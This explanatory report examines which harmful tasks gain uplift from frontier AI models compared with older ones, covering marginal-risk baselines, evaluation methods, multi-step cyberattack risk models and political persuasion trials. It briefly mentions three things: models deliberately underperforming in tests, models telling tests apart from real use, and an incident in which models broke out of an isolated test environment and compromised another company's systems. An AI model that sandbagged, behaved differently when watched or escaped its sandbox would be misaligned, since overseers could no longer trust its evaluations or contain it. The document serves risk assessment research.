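# Which harmful tasks need a frontier AI model, and which an older one can do

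## What it means for a harmful task to need a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. The companies that build them test new ones for their usefulness to criminals, propagandists and terrorists, and then decide whether to release them to everyone. Withholding a model means not releasing it, or releasing it only to vetted users. This keeps the model from honest users too, and its benefit depends on how much harm it prevents, given the models already in circulation.

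Some of those models are closed. Their developers run them on servers they control and use safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans) to limit what users can get. Others are open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify their parameters (the numbers that training produces), so nobody can recall them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

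Uplift is how much a given model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Measuring it requires a comparison with a baseline, which is what the same person could do without that model, using the internet, other tools and other available models. Marginal uplift is the uplift a new model gives over the best model the person could already use. Saturation is the point beyond which a more capable model adds little uplift on a task.

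An everyday task shows how these fit together. The chatbots of 2023 could already turn a clumsy letter to a landlord into polite English. For a tenant who writes English badly, such a chatbot is a large uplift over a dictionary. A model from late 2026 adds almost nothing to that, because the older model's letter was already good enough to send. Letter-writing has saturated, even though models have gone on improving at much else. (People in the field also call a benchmark "saturated" when models score near 100% on it, which is a different matter.)

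A harmful task needs a frontier model when a person could do it with the new model but not with an older one. Much depends on who the person is. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Carter Musheno compares the path to harm to a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs (money, trained staff, equipment and materials), while a novice has few. AI can supply some of the missing rungs, such as information or working code, but not others, such as a trusted audience for propaganda. The same model can therefore give one person the help they need to cause harm and give another nothing useful.

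### The choice of baseline

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people attempt a harmful task. With no AI or internet, 2 would succeed. With a search engine, 10 would succeed, with the best open-weight model 28, and with a new frontier model 30. The new model therefore adds 28 successes compared with no AI or internet, 20 compared with a search engine, and 2 compared with the open-weight model. If everyone the developer turns away uses the open-weight model instead, withholding the new model could prevent only those last 2 successes.

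The model's effect can also look different depending on whether it is stated as a ratio or in absolute terms. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio, U, of people's performance with AI to their performance without it. On the invented figures, U is 15 against no AI, 3 against search and about 1.07 against the open-weight model. If nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. But a ratio doesn't measure how much harm is at stake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

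This way of asking entered the AI debate largely through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their subject was the release of open-weight models, which critics had accused of helping people make weapons, malware and disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues objected that much of this work never said what the models added. A model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen sounds alarming until one notices that the same description is on the public internet. They called the missing quantity marginal risk, the additional risk to society compared with closed models or older technology, and set out six steps for assessing it:

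1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what the models add to that risk.
5. Judge how easily new defences could meet the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but it does not by itself show that open models raise the risk. They also made two trial assessments of their own, as of February 2024. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open models had made such images much easier to produce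 and plausible defences were weak. The cyber assessment describes the models of early 2024 and should not be applied to those of 2026. The method has dated less, and it applies equally to a closed model that a developer is considering withholding.

Companies have since taken up marginal risk in their own safety rules, with a twist. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 compared their models, openly or by implication, with those of rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, reserved the option of weakening their safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that the harm is available anyway. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for that to be true of misuse:

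- Bad actors know that the other model exists and what it can do.
- They can switch to it without much trouble.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

They think the first two are questionable and the last is unlikely. The same doubts apply to the invented example above. If some of the people turned away never find the open-weight model or can't run it, withholding prevents more than 2 successes.

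Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe a further weakness of baselines that include existing AI. If every new model adds 2 successes per 100 over its predecessor, each release looks harmless, but after ten releases the total has risen by 20 per 100. They ask developers to say whether they are comparing with a world without modern AI or with the most risk-enabling models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still use inconsistent baselines. The best available model is the right comparison for deciding whether to withhold a new one, because nobody can withdraw models already in circulation, but that comparison does not show how much the overall danger has grown.

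### Four kinds of evidence

**Benchmarks** are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score a model. They cost little to run and are repeatable, so researchers can use the same test to track models over several years. But they measure only the model, so a high score on a virology exam doesn't show whether a novice could do anything with the answers. The scores can also be unreliable. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a model may deliberately underperform in a public test, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

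Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that hacking benchmarks cover only part of a standard risk assessment, which identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. The benchmarks cover the hazard and part of the frequency. They leave out the damage and whether attackers will adopt the model, which depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more targets, demands less skill or gets past defences. As a warning, Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a decade of research on adversarial examples, which are images subtly altered so that a vision system misreads them. Thousands of papers demonstrated the danger, but they found a striking lack of documented cases in which criminals had used the technique to do harm.

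Their argument is a reason not to treat a high benchmark score as evidence of high risk, but it does not show that the risk is low. Benchmarks are still useful because a low score is fair evidence that a model adds little, provided the testers tested it at its full ability.

In **red-team exercises**, specialists try to get harmful material out of a model despite its safeguards. These exercises show whether the safeguards hold, and they often don't. According to the International AI Safety Report, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got through about half the time. A closed model with unreliable safeguards therefore belongs in the baseline, among the tools a determined person already has. Red-teaming seldom shows uplift because, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, the exercise usually ends once the model produces the harmful text, before anyone checks whether a person could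 act on it or could have found the same thing with a search engine.

**Controlled trials** randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how well they do. Only this design measures uplift directly, because random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the model. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether people added anything to the model's output.

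*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with trials, based on interviews with 16 people who had run them. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students and professionals instead. They have to narrow the task to one route, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Members of the control group can use a chatbot without the researchers knowing. The company behind the model may update it partway through, so that earlier and later participants use different versions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises treating a single study as information about one particular combination of model, task and users. It also finds that organisations disagree on what uplift means. The research institute RAND has counted any gain in human performance, while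 OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next.

Trials on harmful tasks are also scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed the public record in January 2026 and listed nine evaluations. Four gave no sample size, and only one had public data. Eight covered biological, chemical or similar weapons, and one covered hacking. None covered fraud or influence operations. Other kinds of evaluation have not filled the gap. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found that most still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

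**Incident data** are records of harm that people or AI systems have caused or attempted, such as police statistics and developers' reports on misuse. They avoid the artificiality of the other three. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking test had broken out of their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An incident like that shows that a capability works outside the laboratory, but not how often such incidents will happen or whether an older model could have done the same.

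Statistics on many incidents are also hard to interpret because too many things change at once. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for a surge in phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. An industry body, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that had given away free web addresses. These figures could mean that writing the email was never the bottleneck, meaning a step that limits success and that a better model does little to ease, or that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tool.

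Incident data also reveal little about misuse of open-weight models, which matters when deciding whether to withhold a model. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse and report it. Kapoor and colleagues observe that when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer sees nothing by default. A shortage of reported incidents with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that criminals are not using them.

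### Why saturation is hard to establish

To show that a task has saturated, researchers would need to run the same test on several generations of model, with comparable people each time, and find that uplift had stopped rising. Most trials compare only one generation with no AI, so researchers can't tell from them whether uplift is still rising.

Repeating a trial is expensive because each new model needs a new group of participants. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." People recruited six months later have also had six more months of practice with chatbots, so a rise in uplift may come from the users rather than the model.

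Two Anthropic trials in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues come closest to what is needed. In one, on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, U was 1.5 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 with Sonnet 4 and 2.5 with Opus 4. In the other, on a different biological task, U was 1.32 with Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with the later Opus 4.5. U seems to start levelling off in the second trial, where people did 38% better with Opus 4 than with Sonnet 3.7, but only 8% better with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4. But the review could not give a sample size for either trial, so the levelling off may be due to chance. It may also be due to the test, because if many participants already score near the top with the older model, a better one cannot raise their scores much.

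Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating from past trials how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then using each new model's scores to predict its uplift. This could save a lot of time, but it is a poor way to look for saturation. Their proposed formula is linear, so predicted uplift keeps rising with benchmark scores even if people have stopped getting more help.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists, and it falls sharply when success is rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that eventually included 153 novices. The researchers planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI as well. In two groups of 75, that means about 14 successes against 30, and chance rarely produces so wide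 a gap.

In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group succeeded. If AI really doubled the odds of success from a base that low, the expected result would be 5 successes in the internet group and 9 in the AI group, and luck could easily create or erase a difference of four people. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. By the standard formula, a 90% chance would have required more than 400 people in each group.

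Comparing two generations of model is even harder, because the expected difference is smaller. If 12% of people succeed with an older model and 15% with a newer one, a trial needs more than 2,000 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total.

So a finding of "no significant difference" between an old model and a new one falls well short of showing that a task has saturated. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers state beforehand how large an effect would matter and then have to show that the true effect is smaller. They also ask for 95% power, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets a stricter threshold than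 usual for announcing a new effect, which makes a real effect easier to miss unless the trial has more participants. Either standard requires far more participants than most studies of harmful uplift have had. For now, a claim that a harmful task has saturated has to rest mostly on knowledge of which steps hold people up and whether a better model can help with them.

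## Why added capability stops mattering for some tasks and not for others

A harmful task usually takes several steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attempt. A fraudster, for instance, has to reach a victim, win the victim's trust and receive the money. If a task succeeds only when every step succeeds, its chance of success P is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

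Each p is the chance of completing a step if the earlier steps succeeded. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that when a model helps with a step, a person completes it 90% of the time with the oldest of three model generations, 95% with the next and 99% with the newest.

| Chance at each step | One-step task | 30-step task | 30 steps plus one that AI does not touch |
|---|---|---|---|
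| 90% | 90% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 95% | 21% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99% | 74% | 7.4% |

Replacing the oldest model with the newest adds 9 successes per 100 attempts on the one-step task and about 70 on the 30-step task, where the improvement applies at every step.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that the chance of success falls to s at a task length of ln(s) / ln(p). The three generations have at least an even chance of completing tasks of up to 6, 13 and 68 steps. Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 95% adds 7 steps, and raising it from 95% to 99% adds 55. Sinha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made of short tasks can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

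The last column adds a step that has a 10% chance of success whichever model is used, such as getting a particular official to sign a document. Even a model that never made a mistake could not raise the overall chance of success above 10%. Success is still about 17 times as likely with the newest model as with the oldest, because the extra step divides every figure by ten. But the newest model now produces only 7 more successes per 100 attempts than the oldest, instead of 70 more, and a perfect model would add fewer than 3 beyond that.

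Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so we can calculate each step's share of a task's difficulty. The step the models don't help with accounts for 42% of the difficulty with the oldest model and 88% with the newest. Uplift levels off as that share approaches 100%.

### What decides where uplift levels off

The number of steps in a task matters only if the steps depend on one another. An older model will write a hundred unrelated letters nearly as well as a newer one, since one bad letter doesn't spoil the rest. But small differences between models add up when the task is to write a computer program with a hundred parts that all have to work together.

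Added capability stops mattering when the remaining obstacle is physical or social. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Gangs that own ransomware often let affiliates carry out the attacks, and some of the experts thought the hardest part of becoming an affiliate was getting a gang to accept you. One gang, LockBit, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a more capable model doesn't give a newcomer that money or a reputation.

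Added capability also matters for longer when the output must be exact. Thousands of different letters would persuade a landlord to fix a boiler, so a model can be slightly off in many ways and still succeed, but a program with one wrong character may not run. Older models already had a success rate close to 100% on tasks that tolerate error, while the rate on tasks that don't can stay well below 100% for several more generations.

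An older model can match a new one when retrying is easy. If a person using the 90% model can notice a failed step and try it once more, the chance of getting through that step rises to 99%, provided the second try is independent of the first. Over 30 steps, allowing one retry per step raises the chance of success from 4% to 74%, the same as the newest model achieves without retries. Someone who can only repeat the whole task needs more attempts, but 100 attempts at 4% still give about a 99% chance of at least one success. Retrying is practical for someone sending messages to strangers, but not when each attempt takes months or uses up scarce materials, or when the first failure brings the police. In those cases the gap between 90% and 99% matters even on a single step, because the newer model fails a tenth as often.

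How much a model can help an attacker depends on the attacker's own skill. Someone who already completes a step 99% of the time gains almost no reliability from any model, though it may save them time. A novice who succeeds 20% of the time can gain a great deal, and an older model may provide most of that gain. Which skills matter may also be changing. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration and no longer in technical skill. This fits the formula, because once a model can do the individual steps, the remaining difficulty is coordinating them. But the study covers only people Anthropic caught, who may not be typical.

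Finally, p depends on the defender as well as the attacker, so an old model can become less dangerous as defenders adopt better tools. If those tools reduce the attacker's success rate from 95% to 90% per step, the chance of completing all 30 steps of an attack falls from 21% to 4%. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that frontier models strengthen both attack and defence in computer security, but that the costs may favour attackers. Defenders have to find and repair the flaws in their software, and some will be slow to do so.

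### Volume and cost

All of this concerns the chance that one attempt succeeds. The total harm also depends on how many people try, how often they try and how much damage each success does:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P × damage per success

Once P has levelled off, the other terms can continue to grow. A scammer with $1,000 and a 5% chance of success per attempt can make 100 attempts at $10 each and expect 5 successes. If the cost falls to $1, the scammer can make 1,000 attempts and expect 50 successes, even though each attempt is no more convincing. So a finding that a new model writes no better scam messages than an old one shows only that message quality has levelled off.

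Withholding the new model wouldn't necessarily limit the volume of misuse, which often grows because older models become cheaper to run. Withholding could limit the volume only if the new model did something that older ones did badly, such as running many long operations without supervision.

Volume has bottlenecks too. A scammer who sends ten times as many messages needs ten times as many targets and draws more attention from banks and police.

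### The SaferAI risk models

The French nonprofit SaferAI has made the most detailed attempt so far to put numbers into this kind of formula. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, many of whom work there, published models of nine kinds of cyberattack. They chose kinds that had been common and that they expected AI to affect noticeably, so the nine are not a random sample of cybercrime.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated annual harm with late-2025 AI, compared with no AI |
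|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to divert business payments | Largest rise |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data for extortion | Rose |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Phishing to steal and sell login details | Rose |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overwhelming a company's online services | Rose |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a small firm | Rose |
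| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a large firm | Fell |
| Leading state-level cyber unit | Sabotage of a smaller electricity network | Rose |
| Leading state-level cyber unit | Sabotage of a larger electricity network | Rose |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a defence contractor | Fell |

They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it. They kept an objective as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. They then estimated the chance of success at each step, given success at the step before.

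Murray and colleagues' baseline assumes that attackers get no useful help from AI. For ransomware against a small firm, they give each of nine uncertain steps a 50% to 90% chance of success. An attack has to pass all nine, so its chance of technical success is only 6.4%. With 10 gangs each making 200 attacks a year and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the harm comes to about $102 million a year. They estimate separately that about 30% of victims of a successful attack pay the ransom.

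#### How they estimated the effect of AI

Murray and colleagues tied their estimates to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. For each step, they asked how likely the attacker would be to succeed with an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They defined "current" AI by the best published scores they had, 55% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% on BountyBench for OpenAI's o3. They also asked about a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

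SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates for a single attack. According to SaferAI's explainer, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the human experts covered only ransomware against small firms.

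For the other eight attacks, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas, asked each for estimates, and had one human expert check the results for implausible values. They also ran the simulated experts on the small-firm ransomware attack to compare them with the humans. The two groups' estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by less than 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%. These gaps also multiply, and in places the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the simulated one.

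#### What they found

Estimated harm rose with current AI for seven of the nine attacks. It rose most for phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts said this was because AI could already personalise emails and gather information about recipients. Experiments on real recipients, covered in the section on fraud, are a better test of that.

The falls for espionage and for ransomware against large firms are weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers, though they are consistent with AI giving them little help. The simulated experts did argue that current AI might mislead these attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, with less weight on extreme values, and this alone pulled the averages down. Murray and colleagues acknowledge both causes.

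Estimated harm was significantly higher again for the AI with the maximum score on both benchmarks. In the simulated estimates for small-firm ransomware, the most likely figure rose from about $103 million a year with current AI to $196 million with the stronger one. The uncertainty is much larger than this difference, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $9 million to $1.7 billion for current AI and $30 million to $2.9 billion for the stronger one.

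The individual steps roughly fit the formula. The most likely estimate for the chance of getting into the network rose from 66% to 77% between the two levels of AI, while the chance of getting paid stayed near 30%. The human experts disagreed about payment more than about most other steps. Some thought a strong AI would be more persuasive or would find more damaging data to threaten victims with, while others said that company policy and professional negotiators decide whether a firm pays.

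Uplift did not consistently favour low-skilled or high-skilled groups, and none of the four terms in the harm formula dominated across the nine attacks. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of detection and the lack of infrastructure. These results don't rule out that novices gain more, because the amateurs and the state units attacked different targets by different means, and a fair comparison would give both groups the same task.

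The main bottleneck in an attack can change as AI improves, and this is the most useful result for judging saturation. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, ransomware attackers without AI failed more often at gaining administrator rights than at spreading from one machine to others, while those with current AI did the opposite. Breaking in initially was the second-largest bottleneck in both cases, but it mattered less with AI that got top scores on the benchmarks. The human experts expected AI that could solve only the easier benchmark tasks to help little with breaking in, more capable AI to help much more, and further improvements to add little. Two generations of model that could both solve only the easier tasks would therefore give the same uplift, and a researcher comparing them could easily mistake that for saturation.

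#### How much rests on judgement

Attackers don't publish their failure rates, so even the baseline combines scattered statistics with expert opinion. Nobody has measured how a benchmark score translates into success in attacking a real company, and SaferAI had not checked its models against incident data. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

The evidence for the phishing result is particularly weak. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the simulated experts had to infer it from an AI's skill at hacking puzzles. The uplift is also relative to using no AI rather than an older model, so phishing could show the largest uplift even if newer models no longer add to it. The estimate is a reason to take AI-aided phishing seriously, but it is little help in judging the value of withholding a new model.

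The "current" models are also now well behind newer ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability since early 2025. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that such capabilities doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. It then reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Murray and colleagues' estimates for current AI therefore describe late 2025. Their estimates for the stronger, hypothetical AI are probably a closer guide to the frontier models of December 2026.

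### Where the formula misleads

Multiplying the average chances of success at each step gives the right overall chance only if the steps are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose each of two steps works against half of all companies. An attacker succeeds against 25% of companies if the steps are independent, but 50% if both steps work against the same badly protected companies. Attackers who look for weak targets can therefore do much better than the formula suggests. Murray and colleagues partly accounted for this by asking experts about each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded. But *Quantitative AI risk assessment* says that they still treated the risk factors as independent when combining them. In the discussion below the post, SaferAI explains that modelling the links would mean asking experts for even more numbers, which they might estimate badly.

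Dependence between steps can also work against the attacker, because one error can make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. At 99% accuracy per turn, the formula predicts that 86% of runs would still be free of errors after 15 turns, but even the best model in this test was below 50% by then. The models became less accurate as the task went on, and did worse still when the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Making the models larger did not solve the problem, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. So a new kind of model can do much better on long tasks even if it scores hardly any better on single steps.

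The formula is also static, so it doesn't account for how attackers and defenders react to changing conditions. One commenter on SaferAI's post objected that attackers would try far more often if attacks became very profitable, and that companies losing a lot of money would strengthen their defences. He thought it would be better to ask experts directly about total damage, because they could take these reactions into account. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they may each have a different scenario in mind when answering a broad one. But it agreed that being static was probably its models' biggest drawback, and it had not tested the two approaches against each other.

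*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a small expert survey that used the direct approach for computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. The experts' median estimate of annual damage rose two- to fivefold if the AI capability in question became widely available. The commenter has the stronger argument when the goal is to estimate total damage, because reactions by attackers and defenders could outweigh any error in a single step. But estimating the steps separately is more useful for studying saturation, since an overall estimate doesn't show what is holding attackers back or whether a better model would change it.

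The most serious problem is that the ceiling applies to only one way of doing the task, and a new model may remove a step altogether. In the invented example, the newest model gave a 7.4% chance of success because one step had only a 10% chance. If someone finds a route that avoids that step, the newest model's chance rises to 74%. Even the middle model would then give 21%, more than the newest model gave on the old route.

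Criminals have dropped steps without any help from AI. The ransomware gang Cl0p used to both steal its victims' data and lock their files, but Murray and colleagues report that it increasingly just steals the data. Their experts also discussed whether newcomers might avoid needing a gang's approval by using old, publicly available ransomware. Some thought this likely in countries where the law is weak. Others replied that victims pay only when they recognise the name behind the threat, in which case newcomers would still face a social bottleneck, though a different one.

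Such changes are hard to foresee by studying the steps attackers take today. Murray and colleagues concede that their method can't handle new kinds of attack, and that it works poorly even for known ones when AI opens them to new people. If no amateur has attempted an attack, the baseline number of amateur attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero.

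## Influence operations: persuasion and reach

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version of 1.5 billion parameters. The company feared people would use it to write misleading news articles in bulk, impersonate others online and fill social media with faked posts. It released a version less than a tenth of the size, then two larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied the risks. In August, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

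Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, and the one with 774 million scored 6.72. The full model, which was about twice as large again and which OpenAI held back longest, scored 6.91, only about 0.2 higher. In May 2024, OpenAI announced for the first time that it had removed influence operations from its services, as Michigan Public reported in *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024). The long gap before that announcement is weak evidence that nobody misused GPT-2, because people ran the model on their own machines, where OpenAI couldn't see them.

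An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide their identity. Its effect is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by how much its content changes their opinions on average. OpenAI's fears in 2019 were mostly about the content. A better model can improve the content directly, but better writing doesn't bring it an audience.

### Single messages

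In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They had 24 models write 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten American political issues. They randomly assigned 25,982 US adults to read a model's message, a human's message or nothing, and asked how much they agreed with the position the messages argued for. They gave the open-weight models the same further training so that differences between those models would mostly reflect size.

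A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. On the fitted curve, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 2.9 points, so going from 70 billion to 700 billion gains only as much as going from 7 billion to 70 billion. Two frontier models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than messages written by humans.

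A logarithmic curve never goes completely flat, and a difference can be real without being statistically significant, so neither result shows that persuasiveness stops rising with model size. The reason the larger models did better is stronger evidence that it does. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages for whether they were legible, kept to the topic and argued for the assigned side. They estimated that models averaging 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody. Once they adjusted for this score, size no longer made a significant difference. The frontier models already had full marks, so a larger model could not improve on this score. However, they had not planned this analysis in advance, and they did not train any model to persuade, so a specially trained one might do better.

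### Conversations

A chatbot can answer objections, which a written message can't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and more than a third of the effect of its conversations remained a month later.

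The study compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times more computing power in training | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion, on two open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The most effective prompt instead of a basic one | 2.3 |
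| Personal data about the listener | 0.4 |

Gains from size diminish in conversation too, since each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same small amount. Among the companies' own models, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 probably took more than five times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o, but it moved opinion by 10.5 points, while the newer version of GPT-4o moved it by 11.8. Personal data helped so little that the common fear of AI tailoring its arguments to each voter looks exaggerated, at least for the kinds of data the researchers tried.

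But persuasiveness had not clearly levelled off, because further training could still raise it. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the study's curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. A new model could therefore be more persuasive than the last one without being larger.

These gains don't require a frontier model. Extra training raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Similar training added only about 0.6 points on average to the companies' own models, so the gap between small and large models narrowed. An operator with some technical skill could therefore get much of the benefit of a withheld model by training a small one.

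#### Trials with newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. Conversations with AI raised the share of people in favour of making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. An earlier study of Claude 3.5 in a similar setting found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

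The study's own results only partly support this. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models tested in November 2025. Its conversations shifted 11.8% of people, against 18.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet its developer, xAI, had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on a broad exam of expert knowledge. General capability is evidently a poor guide to persuasiveness when comparing models from different companies.

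The newer GPT-5 may be more persuasive than GPT-4.1, judging by how each compared with Grok 4, which took part in both experiments. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than Grok 4 in August (11.7 points against 12.7), while GPT-5 did better than Grok 4 in November (14.5 against 10.7). The comparison is imperfect because the chatbots argued only against a higher minimum wage in August, but against whatever each participant already believed in November.

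Newer models have also been more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The AI's average effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points, while the 2025 study had estimated 15.9 points for its best combination of model, training and prompt. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different issues and control groups, but it shows no sign of a large improvement.

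The models' advantage over human debaters came from writing more and faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that AI's advantage over a skilled human writer will be small on social media, where posts are short. An operator would still save a lot of money by using AI, since champion debaters are scarce and expensive.

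Most of the effect also wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

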